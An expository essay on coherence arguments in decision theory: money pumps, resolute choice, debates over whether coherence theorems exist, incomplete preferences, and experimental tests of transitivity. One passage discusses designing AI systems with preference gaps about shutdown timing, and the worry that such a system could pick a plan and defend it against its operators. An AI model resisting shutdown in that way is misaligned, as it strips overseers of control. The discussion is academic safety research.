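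But the coin toss dominates the raincoat only if Ada judges the toss by its average. The toss might leave her in the rain with a utility of 0, which is worse than the raincoat's 2. The theorem therefore assumes that she has numerical utilities and averages them over known chances, which is most of what premise 1 was meant to prove. The theorem adds the probability of rain.

### Two money pumps

Money-pump arguments take the axioms one at a time. Suppose Nora, with her cyclic preferences, holds a ticket to the sea. A trader offers her a week at home for the ticket and £1. She prefers home, so she pays. He then offers her the mountains for another £1, and finally the sea for another £1. If each preference is worth more than £1 to her, she accepts every offer and ends up with her original ticket and £3 less. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) tells the same story about a university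 dean who takes a $20 bribe each time a new professor changes contracts.

The pump for independence uses a chance event. Let X be $1 million for certain, Y a 90% chance of $5 million, and Z nothing. Omar has preferences of a kind named after the economist Maurice Allais:

X ≻ Y, but 0.5Y + 0.5Z ≻ 0.5X + 0.5Z.

In Yudkowsky's version of the money pump, an agent starts with a gamble on a fair coin. He gets X, a certain $1 million, if it lands tails and nothing if it lands heads. Before the toss, he pays a cent to replace X with Y, a 90% chance of $5 million, because he prefers a 45% chance of $5 million overall to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the coin lands tails, he has Y, and he pays another cent to change it back to X.

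| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Omar refuses both swaps | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Omar accepts both swaps | −$0.01 | $999,999.98 |

He is worse off however the coin lands.

### Agents who see the trades coming

Nora considers each offer as if it were the last, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. A naive agent does slightly better, because she picks the best plan available at the start, but she doesn't ask whether she will carry it out. If Omar is naive, he plans to swap X for Y and keep Y, pays the first cent, and then abandons the plan when the coin lands tails.

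Losing to someone who knows more than you do isn't necessarily irrational, so Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance. Such an agent can use backward induction. She works out what she would do at the last choice, uses that prediction to decide the one before it, and so on back to the start. Nora foresees that she would give up the mountains for the sea at the last offer. Accepting the second offer would therefore take her back to the sea, and she would rather be at home, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second. She has paid £1 for a week at home, which nobody was offering her for free. Omar foresees that he would switch back to X, so he doesn't pay the first cent.

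Foresight defeats both pumps, but Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that it no longer helps. The trader now begins by offering to go away for £1. If Nora refuses, he will offer to exchange her ticket for the mountains, and if she refuses that too, for a week at home. She reasons from the end:

- At the last offer, she would give up the sea for home.
- Refusing the mountains would therefore leave her at home, so she would take the mountains.
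- Refusing to pay would therefore send her to the mountains, and she would rather have the sea and £1 less.

She pays £1 to keep a ticket she could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer. If small changes in her wealth don't alter her preferences, a longer version of the scheme can take more than $1 million from her.

A similar change makes Omar lose money. He now starts with the mixture that contains Y, and he knows that if the coin lands tails, the trader will offer to swap Y for X. He would accept, so leaving that offer open amounts to holding the mixture that contains X, which he likes less. He therefore pays a cent in advance to rule out the offer.

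Critics object that backward induction usually makes the odd assumption that an agent will trust herself to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice. In these versions, however, the choice that backward induction recommends ends the series, so Gustafsson needs to assume only that Nora trusts herself as long as she hasn't made a mistake.

In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) use the same weaker assumption against people who dislike unknown odds. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds an unknown mix. Someone prefers betting on the known urn, whether the winning colour is red or black. Suppose one ball is drawn from each urn, and she will learn whether their colours match but not what the colours are. If they match, a bet on either urn pays the same, so she has no reason to prefer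 one. If they don't, a red bet on one urn is equivalent to a black bet on the other, so she can't prefer the known urn for both colours. She can therefore predict that, for at least one colour, her preference will disappear or reverse whatever she learns, and a trader can use this to take money from her. The proof assumes that her preferences are complete and transitive.

### Agents who stick to a plan

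Nora could also decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then stick to that decision. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this "resolute choice" in a 1990 book.

In *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, Jaffray shows what an agent can gain from resolute choice. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent can commit now to betting on black if a coin lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. This gives her a chance of exactly one-third of winning £100, plus a bonus of, say, £1 whether she wins or not. Or she can wait for the toss and then either make the same bet with a £2 bonus or bet on red with no bonus. Waiting and making the same bet would pay £1 more whatever happened. But if she dislikes unknown odds enough to give up £2 to avoid them, she foresees that she would switch to red after the toss, so she commits now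 and takes the dominated option. A resolute agent waits, sticks to her plan and gets the £2 bonus.

In return, she has to give up the principle that only what is still possible should affect a choice. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 forum post, relies on a theorem that Peter Hammond published in 1988. The theorem says that an agent's preferences must satisfy independence if she always carries out her plans and her choices depend only on what is still possible. An agent who drops the second condition can violate independence, carry out her plans and never lose to a pump. If Omar plans to hold Y and does so when the coin lands tails, the trader gets only one cent, for a swap that Omar wanted. The post also claims that agents who use backward induction are immune to money pumps, but this is wrong for agents like Omar, who pays a cent for nothing in Gustafsson's version.

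Gustafsson thinks resolute choice stops looking reasonable once someone explains how it works. If Nora prefers home to the sea at the last offer and still refuses, she is acting against her own preference. If adopting the plan changes her preferences, that doesn't defend her earlier ones. If the plan makes her unable to accept, she has an option that wasn't part of the original problem.

Finally, Nora might care about keeping to her plans, or about not being a victim. She would then count "the sea, having paid for what I already had" as a worse outcome than "the sea with £1 less". Gustafsson, whose rule for telling outcomes apart is much like Broome's, replies that caring about this difference is irrational, because the wasted chance is already a sunk cost by the time she could care about it.

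These objections are strong if one accepts that only the remaining options matter, which McClennen denies. People often keep resolutions after the original reason for them no longer motivates them, and it isn't obvious that this is always irrational. The objections also bear far more on the normative version of the coherence argument than on the predictive one, because Nora still has her £1 even if her resolve is irrational. Jaffray raises a more practical doubt about whether a person's later selves would go along with the plan. He suggests that they might, since they share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another.

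### How much rests on completeness

Gustafsson wants to show that rationality requires all the axioms, but cycles are only one way to violate transitivity. A coffee drinker might be unable to taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar, or between two and three, but able to tell one from three and prefer three. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent between neighbouring cups and has no cycle of strict preferences. Gustafsson describes three lotteries over the cups. Each is as good as the next in two cases and better in the third, with the last compared with the first. If she prefers lotteries that are never worse and sometimes better, her preferences among these three form a cycle, which the trader can exploit.

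| Requirement | Violations that the argument covers | Does it assume completeness? |
|---|---|---|
| No cycles | Cycles of strict preference | No |
| Transitivity | Also violations that involve indifference | Yes |
| Weak independence | Preferences that reverse inside a mixture | No |
| Independence, as the standard theorem needs it | Also preferences that turn into indifference inside a mixture | Yes, and transitivity |
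| Continuity | Refusing to trade off even the smallest chances | Yes, and transitivity and independence |

Omar's preference reverses, so the argument for weak independence covers him. It doesn't cover someone who prefers X to Y but is indifferent between the two mixtures. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson concedes that arguing for the versions of independence strong enough for the standard theorem requires notably stronger assumptions.

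For the continuity axiom, Gustafsson considers someone who would like a second candy bar but won't accept any chance of sudden death to get it. A trader could charge this person a fixed sum to remove any risk of death, however small. Gustafsson calls this "almost a money-pump argument", because the person does get a slightly lower chance of dying for the money.

He gives a separate money pump argument for completeness, which needs further assumptions. If it fails, so do his arguments for transitivity, full independence and continuity. That would leave only his arguments against strict cycles and against preferences that reverse inside mixtures, and an agent can avoid both without having a utility function.

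### Are there any coherence theorems?

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued against premise 1 in a forum post called *There are no coherence theorems*. He defined a coherence theorem as one that implies that agents risk pursuing dominated strategies unless they can be described as maximizing expected utility. No result in the first table above fits that definition.

Rohin Shah replied that the definition was odd. He argued that a plain-English summary of a theorem always omits some assumptions, and that the complete class theorem does give the result for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. He also offered a small theorem. If an agent puts a price on every switch from one possible world to another, and no trader can profit from a series of switches that ends where it began, then the agent's preferences contain no cycles. Shah acknowledged that pricing every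 switch assumes completeness, and Thornley pointed out that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility.

The two largely agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether the omission matters. It clearly matters for human values, because a large part of the argument's purpose was to settle whether people's preferences must be complete and transitive. Yudkowsky had himself added a footnote describing his examples as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

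Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, still uses the term loosely, calling the von Neumann–Morgenstern result a classical coherence theorem. Levine gives a separate reason to expect agents to fit it: competition weeds out those who pay to go around in cycles. That reason supports only the absence of cycles, not all four axioms.

The forum user Valdes, in *Let’s look for coherence theorems*, tried to state a version that might be true: in any game, every strategy that maximizes no expected utility is dominated. Valdes then found a counterexample. A player may refuse to play, or may name a whole number. If it matches a hidden number she loses, and otherwise she wins. She prefers winning to refusing and refusing to losing. Refusing is undominated, because any number she names might be the hidden one. But suppose winning is better than refusing by a units of utility, and losing is worse than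 refusing by b. Naming a number n, which has probability q of being the hidden one, is better than refusing when

(1 − q)a − qb > 0, that is, when q < a/(a + b).

The probabilities of infinitely many numbers can't add up to more than 1, so some number always has a q small enough that refusing doesn't maximize expected utility, even if losing is a million times as bad as winning is good. The counterexample depends on there being infinitely many numbers. With only ten, someone who thought them equally likely would do best to refuse if losing was more than nine times as bad for them as winning was good. Valdes leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed maximum length.

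### What incoherence costs people

Even a perfect money pump wouldn't show that people lose anything. Gustafsson says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects. He holds that whether someone is rational can't depend on the situations she happens to meet, so it doesn't matter to his argument how rare Nora's trader is. But that rarity matters a great deal to the claim that people must become coherent or suffer for it, because Nora loses her £1 only if she meets someone who knows her preferences, can supply all three holidays, and finds the scheme worth his time.

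Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, reviewed the existing literature for such losses and found little evidence that incoherence harms people or, where it does, that they would fail to learn to avoid it. They add that useful rules of behaviour can produce incoherence. Their idea of coherence is broader than the four axioms and includes Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs. Latest Thinking's *Does Logically Incoherent Decision-Making Really Have Negative Consequences?*, which presents the study, gives the example of a patient who reacts differently to a 90% success rate than to a 10% failure rate. It reports Gigerenzer's view that the supposed harm of incoherence isn't real. The review supports a weaker claim, since the lack of evidence may only mean that few researchers have measured these losses.

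Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) looked for losses in one case by surveying economists about PSA testing, a screening test for prostate cancer. They found no evidence that respondents whose beliefs broke the rules of probability were worse off. However, the men's beliefs about the test's pros and cons didn't explain whether they had taken it, so inconsistent beliefs could have done little harm. Because the survey is about beliefs, it also provides little evidence about cyclic preferences.

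The most direct measure for preferences comes from grocery purchases. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) calculate how much money a trader could extract from a shopper whose purchases don't fit any stable ranking. Suppose a shopper spends £20 on basket X in a week when basket Y would have cost £19.50. Later she spends £20 on Y when X would have cost £19.30. She passes over the cheaper basket each time, so her choices suggest that she prefers X to Y and Y to X. A trader who bought the cheaper basket each time and sold her the one she wanted for £20 would make 50p + 70p = £1.20, or 3% of her spending (ignoring the problem of storing the food).

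In panel data on households' food spending, Echenique and colleagues found many violations, but the amounts were mostly small. Allowing for errors in the data, they couldn't reject the hypothesis that the consumers were rational. In their earlier working paper, *Revealed Preference Tests using Supermarket Data* (2010), they instead described most households as deviating from rationality but coming close to it.

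This is good evidence that ordinary shoppers' inconsistencies would be worth little to a trader. But no trader was extracting the money, and some apparent violations may just be changes of taste between shopping trips. Buying groceries at posted prices also involves no lotteries, so we can't use the data to estimate how much violating independence costs.

The amount also depends on the standard of consistency. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) distinguishes two notions of a money pump, which correspond to two notions of utility maximization. One common standard requires that an extra pound always be worth the same to the shopper. Someone who buys less food when money is tight can fail this standard while maximizing a stable utility function.

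Small losses weaken Levine's argument from competition, at least for people doing their weekly shopping. Competition can remove an inconsistency only if somebody exploits it or if it puts whoever has it at a disadvantage to rivals. Professional gamblers look for inconsistent odds and will soon exploit a bookmaker who posts them. A household that would lose 3% of its food budget to a hypothetical trader has no comparable reason to change.

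## Must a value system rank every pair of options?

Much of the coherence argument depends on completeness, an axiom that decision theorists have long doubted. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. He thought it described real life inaccurately, as other axioms do, but he also found this one hard to accept as a requirement of rationality.

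### Indifference and preferential gaps

Suppose Iris can have either a jewelled Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and she doesn't prefer one to the other. The example is Thornley's, and it leaves open whether she is indifferent. To find out, we can add a dollar to the egg. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. If Iris is indifferent between the egg and the album, the extra dollar should settle her choice in the same way. If she still has no preference, she has a preferential gap:

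egg + $1 ≻ egg, but neither egg + $1 ≿ album nor album ≿ egg + $1.

This small-improvement test assumes transitivity. The coffee drinker who can't taste the difference one lump of sugar makes finds two lumps as good as either one or three. She also fails to respond to a small improvement, but her preferences are complete and violate transitivity. Iris's behaviour alone may not show whether her preferences are incomplete or intransitive, though no utility function represents them in either case.

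The fact that people make choices doesn't show that their preferences are complete, though this is a common defence of completeness. If Iris has to take something home, she may pick arbitrarily, which fits a gap in her preferences as well as it fits indifference. If she is offered the same choice every day and takes the egg on some days and the album on others, that also fits both. We learn more by checking whether she goes on doing this after someone adds the dollar. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists some ordinary reasons why a comparison may stay unresolved, such as unclear features of the options or too little time to work out the answer.

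A theorist can also make completeness true by definition. Savage worked with the relation "is not preferred to", which is complete as long as nobody prefers each of two things to the other. With this relation, Iris's preferences violate transitivity instead. She prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, but transitivity would rule this out, because she doesn't prefer the egg with the dollar to the album, or the album to the egg.

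In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson answers a different objection, that nobody can remember a ranking of every pair of options. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one compared them. A calculator similarly stores a method for working out sums rather than every sum. This deals with limited memory but not with Iris's case, because she has compared the options and still has no ranking.

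Philosophers disagree about how to describe cases like hers. On the simplest reading, the egg and the album are incomparable for her, so her preferences violate completeness. Ruth Chang holds instead that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Chang's argument starts from a pair that is clearly comparable, such as the album and a cheap painted egg. A slight improvement to the egg shouldn't make a comparable pair incomparable, so after many such improvements the Fabergé egg should still be comparable with the album. Parity also violates completeness, because the axiom allows only preference and indifference.

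John Broome thinks such cases are typically vague. There may be no fact about whether the album is better, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. On one common account of vagueness, a statement is true if it holds on every acceptable way of making the vague words precise. If each precise version of Iris's ranking is complete, then "one of the two is at least as good as the other" is true, although nothing settles which. Gustafsson (2015) accordingly treats incomplete and indeterminate preferences as separate possibilities in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*.

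Finally, Iris may have a complete ranking but not know what it is, in which case more self-examination might reveal her preference. The small-improvement test can't distinguish between these readings, because Iris would hesitate over the extra dollar on any of them.

### A money pump for gaps

Iris now owns the egg (A). A trader will offer her the album (B) for it. If she accepts, he will offer to return the egg for the album plus $1, which would leave her with the egg and a dollar less (A−).

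```
Step 1 ─┬─ keep A ────────────────────────→  A   (egg)
        └─ take B ─── Step 2 ─┬─ keep B ──→  B   (album)
                              └─ take A− ─→  A−  (egg, $1 less)
```

Suppose someone prefers A to A−, but has a gap in her preferences between A and B and another between B and A−. Her preferences then don't rule out trading A for B, or B for A−. If she makes both trades, she ends up with A− when she could have kept A.

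Chang suggested this pump in 1997. It is weaker than the pump for cycles because Nora could not refuse an offer without acting against her preferences, whereas Iris can refuse either of hers without doing so. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and admits that it is a poor way to make money. If Iris takes the album and refuses the second offer, the trader has only exchanged an album for an egg.

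Thornley proposes a rule that removes even the risk by forbidding you to choose an option when you strictly prefer one you have already turned down. Once Iris has turned down A, she can't take A−, so she keeps the album.

To stick to her plan of refusing every offer, Nora had to turn down a week at home that she preferred to the sea. Thornley's rule never requires Iris to make such a sacrifice if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her later choices. To see why, let X be the option she turns down at step 1, and let Y and Z be the options at step 2.

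1. If she preferred X to both Y and Z, she would have foreseen that going on could only make things worse, and she would have taken X. So at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X.
2. The rule restricts her only if the other one, say Y, is worse than X. It then tells her to take Z.
3. Taking Z would go against her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z.
4. But then X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, so X ≻ Z by transitivity. Both Y and Z would be worse than X, which step 1 ruled out.

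The same reasoning works when there are more options at step 2. If Z is not worse than X, then nothing she prefers to Z is worse than X either, so the rule never forbids an option that she prefers to all the ones it allows.

The rule does make her choice depend on the past, since a stranger who owned only the album could accept the trader's second offer and Iris can't. Gustafsson objects that A is no longer available at step 2, so having turned it down is a sunk cost and should not affect her decision. He concludes that the mistake is at step 1. Taking the album might lead to A− and can't lead to anything she prefers to A, so a cautious agent keeps the egg.

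Such caution protects Iris from this trader but exposes her to another. He makes up to four offers and leaves as soon as she accepts one:

1. She pays $1 and keeps the egg.
2. She pays $2 and keeps the egg.
3. She swaps the egg for the album.
4. She swaps the egg and $1 for the album.

If she refuses everything, she keeps the egg for nothing. Suppose that her gap between the egg and the album is wide enough that these small payments don't make her prefer one to the other. She might then accept or refuse the fourth offer, so refusing the third risks leaving her with the album and $1 less, and can't lead to anything she prefers to the album. If she is cautious, she therefore accepts the third offer. That makes the second offer a choice between the album and the egg with $2 less, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving her with the egg and $2 less,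 and can't lead to anything she prefers to the egg with $1 less, so she accepts the first offer and pays $1.

One reply is that Iris could refuse all four offers, since each refusal is consistent with her preferences and together they leave her no worse off. Gustafsson considers someone who is certain she would break later ties harmlessly. He answers that she could still rationally choose either option at the last offer, because only the options available then count. The dispute is therefore about the principle that McClennen rejects and Thornley's rule violates. As with Nora's resolve, it matters mainly to the normative argument. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) acknowledge in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that money pumps against gaps need more assumptions than the best ones against cycles.

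### Does the rule amount to complete preferences?

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) extends Thornley's result to longer series of choices and to choices that involve chance. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers at each point the plans that are acceptable to her now and picks one that no other such plan beat at an earlier point. An agent who follows this rule never carries out a plan when she strictly prefers another that was available. If she picks her plan afresh at each step, the proof requires that the chance of an event not depend on what she plans to do after it, but this assumption isn't needed if she uses a form of backward induction.

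The rule doesn't even require transitivity. Petersen adapts it from a rule that Richard Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley's rule requires only Suzumura consistency: no cycle of "at least as preferred as" may contain a strict preference. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley also argues that agents with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time, using a puzzle about someone who can't compare a scuba holiday with a safari.

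Petersen was replying to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that gaps make agents pursue dominated strategies. Suppose the trader will swap Iris's egg for the album, and then swap the album for the egg plus $1. If she trades only when she strictly prefers what she is offered, she refuses the album and never gets the dollar. Petersen points out that this assumes she looks only one step ahead and keeps what she has by default. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, she sees that she can get the egg plus $1, so keeping the plain egg is no longer acceptable. She takes the album, and may then keep it or trade it.

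But under this rule she now gives up the egg for the album every time, although she has no preference between them. In the comments on Petersen's post, Wentworth argues that once an agent has picked a plan, it behaves from then on like an agent with complete preferences that favour that plan. This matters in practice because Thornley hopes to design AI systems with preference gaps between shutting down sooner and shutting down later, so that they have no reason to interfere with the off switch. The design would fail if a system picked a plan at the start and then defended it against its operators.

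Petersen replies that we have to distinguish the plans a rule permits from the one an agent happens to pick. Once a mule that can't compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay. Complete preferences also make the wrong predictions when the options change. Suppose Iris picks the album when she could have had the egg or the egg plus $1. A ranking that puts the album first fits that choice, but tomorrow she may pick the egg plus $1 from the same three options. Ranking the album and the egg plus $1 equally would allow both choices, but it would also imply that she prefers the album plus $1 to the egg plus $1, and she doesn't.

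Petersen's argument about choices the agent foresees is conceptual, not a formal proof. The formal results cover offers she hadn't considered possible. If these offers only rearrange options she already knew about, the rule leaves her as free to choose as before. New options can restrict her, but only to a limited extent. Suppose her options fall into classes, and two options are comparable exactly when they belong to the same class. Then she may always choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes.

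Any single series of choices fits some complete ranking, just as the robot's twitches fit a utility function over histories. But a gap in Iris's ranking still affects what Iris might have chosen from the same options on another day, or from slightly better ones. Whether such gaps are enough to keep an off switch safe depends on the rest of the system's design, and Petersen agrees that Dynamic Strong Maximality alone doesn't guarantee it.

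### Arguments that involve no trades

Rules about options already turned down can't help with a problem that arises in a single choice. The philosopher Caspar Hare described one in 2010, now known as opaque sweetening. Someone tosses a fair coin, and Iris must choose one of two gambles:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | egg | album |
| Sweetened | album + $1 | egg + $1 |

The sweetened gamble gives her the same chances of the same prizes, with a dollar added, so it seems she ought to prefer it. This follows from Stochastic Dominance, the principle that a gamble is preferable if it gives you better chances of getting outcomes you prefer. Yet if the coin lands heads, she won't prefer the album plus $1 to the egg, and if it lands tails, she won't prefer the egg plus $1 to the album. According to a principle called Statewise Maximality, she may therefore lack a preference between the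 gambles. If gaps are permissible, one of these principles is false, so someone who finds both compelling has a reason to reject gaps.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern framework assumes an answer, since it describes a lottery only by the probability of each prize and ignores which side of the coin brings it. Francis and Gustafsson argue for the same answer. They first reject the idea that Iris can always adopt in advance the attitudes she knows she will have later. Suppose one ticket gives her the egg plus $1 on heads and the plain egg on tails, and another does the reverse. She should be indifferent between the tickets now, even though she knows she won't be once the coin has landed.

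They then show that she shouldn't care which side of the coin brings the egg and which brings the album. Besides transitivity and the sure-thing principle, they need one assumption about easy comparisons. If one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect she cares about, she doesn't mind which side of the coin brings which. This covers the egg and getting neither prize, and also the album and getting neither. Now take four gambles over three equally likely states:

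| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | egg | album | neither |
| G₂ | neither | album | egg |
| G₃ | album | neither | egg |
| G₄ | album | egg | neither |

Each gamble differs from the next by a swap between "neither" and one of the prizes, so Iris is indifferent between neighbours and, by transitivity, between G₁ and G₄. These two have the same outcome in state 3, so the sure-thing principle allows her to ignore that state. G₁ and G₄ then differ only by a swap between the egg and the album, so she is indifferent between the plain gamble and its mirror image, which gives the album on heads and the egg on tails. The sweetened gamble adds a dollar to both outcomes of the mirror image, so she must prefer it to the plain one. Someone who accepts this argument can keep gaps and give up Statewise Maximality.

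Lederman derives a conflict from a weaker principle, Negative Dominance: if you prefer one lottery to another, you must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The sweetened gamble passes this test, because Iris prefers the egg plus $1 to the egg. The principle is hardly controversial for people with complete preferences, because for them it rules out preferring a lottery whose best outcome is no better than the other lottery's worst.

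Lederman's example is a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. Write (4, −2) for gaining four apples and losing two oranges, and (0, 0) for no change. She has a gap between (0, 0) and (4, −2), and another between (0, 0) and (−2, 4). By Negative Dominance, she can't prefer a coin toss between the two trades to no change. But suppose she values a gamble on one kind of fruit at its average. Independence then leads to the opposite conclusion:

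1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is exactly as good as no change, and so is an even chance of gaining or losing four oranges.
2. By independence, an equal four-way draw between (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) is also exactly as good as no change.
3. Add four oranges to the second prize and four apples to the last. The draw between (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, −4) is now better than no change.
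4. The prizes (4, 0) and (4, −4) differ only in oranges, so an even chance of each is as good as (4, −2). Similarly, an even chance of (0, 4) and (−4, 4) is as good as (−2, 4). By independence, the whole draw is as good as a coin toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4).

So she must prefer the coin toss to no change, although she doesn't prefer either of its outcomes to no change. Lederman derives a similar conflict for people who value each extra apple less than the last, so the problem doesn't depend on valuing gambles at their exact average.

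One way out is to insist on completeness. Lederman instead gives up independence and constructs a consistent theory that keeps both gaps and Negative Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. They use the example of an applicant comparing a job that offers $160,000 and 35 days of vacation with a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. She could sensibly prefer the fixed offer to the toss without preferring it to either package. The example is persuasive because it explains her preference. She cares about money and time, and the fixed offer gives her more of both than the toss's average of $150,000 and 30 days.

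In *Share the Sugar* (2024), Tarsney, Lederman and Spears use Negative Dominance to argue against gaps in the ranking of outcomes by how good they are, as distinct from gaps in anyone's preferences. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, even if the artist's life is slightly improved. In one lottery, a coin decides which of two people becomes the artist and which the banker. In the other, both become artists with slightly improved lives if the coin lands heads, and both become bankers if it lands tails. The second lottery gives each person better prospects, so it seems better overall. But two artists, or two bankers, are incomparable with one of each, so Negative Dominance implies that the second lottery isn't better.

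Tarsney and colleagues present this as an argument for completeness, but they think people who believe in incomparability should respond by rejecting Negative Dominance. That response is especially natural if gaps in the ranking are a kind of vagueness. In that case, every precise version of the ranking may favour a lottery even if the versions disagree about which of its outcomes are improvements.

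### A set of utility functions

If we keep transitivity and independence but give up completeness and Negative Dominance, we can still represent preferences with numbers, but we need more than one utility function. Aumann took the first step in 1962 by showing that, under a suitable continuity condition, a single utility function can give L a higher expected utility than M whenever the agent strictly prefers L to M. But that function may also give L the higher expected utility when she has no preference between them.

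Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a full representation theorem in 2004. Take a finite set of outcomes and a preference relation on the lotteries over them, with each lottery at least as preferred as itself. The relation satisfies transitivity, independence and a continuity condition if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries L and M:

L ≿ M if and only if EUᵤ(L) ≥ EUᵤ(M) for every u in U.

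The continuity condition is that if L₁ ≿ M₁, L₂ ≿ M₂ and so on, and the two sequences of lotteries approach L and M, then L ≿ M. The earlier continuity axiom would be too strong here because it requires an exact point of indifference.

Suppose two utility functions represent Iris's preferences. One gives more weight to an object's price, and the other to its sentimental value. A small painting scores moderately well on both.

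| | u₁ (price) | u₂ (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Egg and album | 1 | 1 |
| Egg | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Album | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Painting | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between egg and album | 0.55 | 0.55 |

She prefers having both objects to having either alone, because u₁ and u₂ both rank having both higher. They rank the egg and the album in opposite orders, so she has a gap between those two. An extra dollar raises an object's utility slightly on both scales, but not enough to make the rankings match. Sweetening both sides of the coin toss raises its expected utility on both scales, so she prefers the sweetened gamble to the plain one, as Stochastic Dominance requires.

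Calibration no longer gives a single number. A draw that yields both objects with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of p on each scale. Iris prefers the egg if p is 0.4 or less, and the draw if p is 0.7 or more. Between those values she has a gap, and she is not indifferent at any value of p. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø 2022) develops ways to measure how incomplete someone's preferences are, and shows how greater incompleteness appears in the representation. Beliefs, like tastes, can be unsettled. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) shows that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms for uncertain choices leaves a convex set of expected utilities, in which the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world.

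The representation also violates Negative Dominance. Iris prefers the coin toss to the painting, since 0.55 is greater than 0.5 on both scales, but she prefers neither the egg nor the album to the painting. If she only compares the painting with each object in turn, she finds nothing she prefers to it, but if she can toss a coin to choose between the egg and the album, she does better by her own standards to toss it. Ada's raincoat likewise lost to a coin toss between taking the umbrella and leaving it.

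The theorem doesn't imply that Iris contains two sub-agents, corresponding to u₁ and u₂, who must both approve each choice. Even the number of functions is partly arbitrary. Adding their average, which gives 0.55 to both the egg and the album, wouldn't change any of her preferences, because whenever u₁ and u₂ rank two options the same way, so does their average.

If Iris used only the average, she would be maximizing expected utility and would never act against a preference she has now. But she would also be indifferent between the egg and the album, so adding a dollar to either one would make her prefer it. A theorist who attributes this utility function to her gets all her actual preferences right but adds others that she doesn't have.

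## Do people's choices satisfy the axioms?

Nora's cycle, Omar's reversal and Iris's gap are invented examples, and each violates a different axiom. Researchers have looked for the same patterns in real people since the 1950s, mostly by offering them choices between small gambles. The main difficulty is that people often choose differently when they face the same choice twice, so one odd choice may be a slip rather than evidence that their preferences violate an axiom.

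### Transitivity

The best-known evidence for cyclic preferences comes from an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles in which the prize fell slightly as the chance of winning rose. They ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of $28.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $22.40, in 2007 dollars. Tversky thought some people would ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize, but would notice the large difference between the first and last gambles and choose the better chance. Their choices would then form a cycle. He screened 18 volunteers, kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles, and offered them each of the ten possible pairs 20 times.

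Because his subjects' choices varied, Tversky counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if she chose it more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), show what is wrong with this criterion. A student meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her a choice of two places. She chooses the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two-thirds of the time. By Tversky's criterion her preferences are cyclic. In fact she always picks whichever place is closer to the room where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day:

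| Day | Her ranking, closest first |
|---|---|
| Monday | alumni centre, library, coffee shop |
| Wednesday | library, coffee shop, alumni centre |
| Friday | coffee shop, alumni centre, library |

Her preferences change from day to day but are transitive every day. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test, the triangle inequality. If someone has a transitive ranking on every occasion, the frequencies of her choices must satisfy

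P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Suppose she prefers A to B on 90% of occasions and B to C on 90%. She must then hold both preferences on at least 80% of occasions, and whenever she does, she also prefers A to C. So if she chooses A over C only 70% of the time, changing her mind can't explain it. The adviser barely passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the most the test allows.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, six of his eight subjects broke the inequality, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of five gambles. Only two of the 54 sets of choices violated the inequality significantly, both from the same student. They estimated that the test would catch about three-quarters of the alternatives to transitive preferences, so low statistical power probably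 doesn't explain the result.
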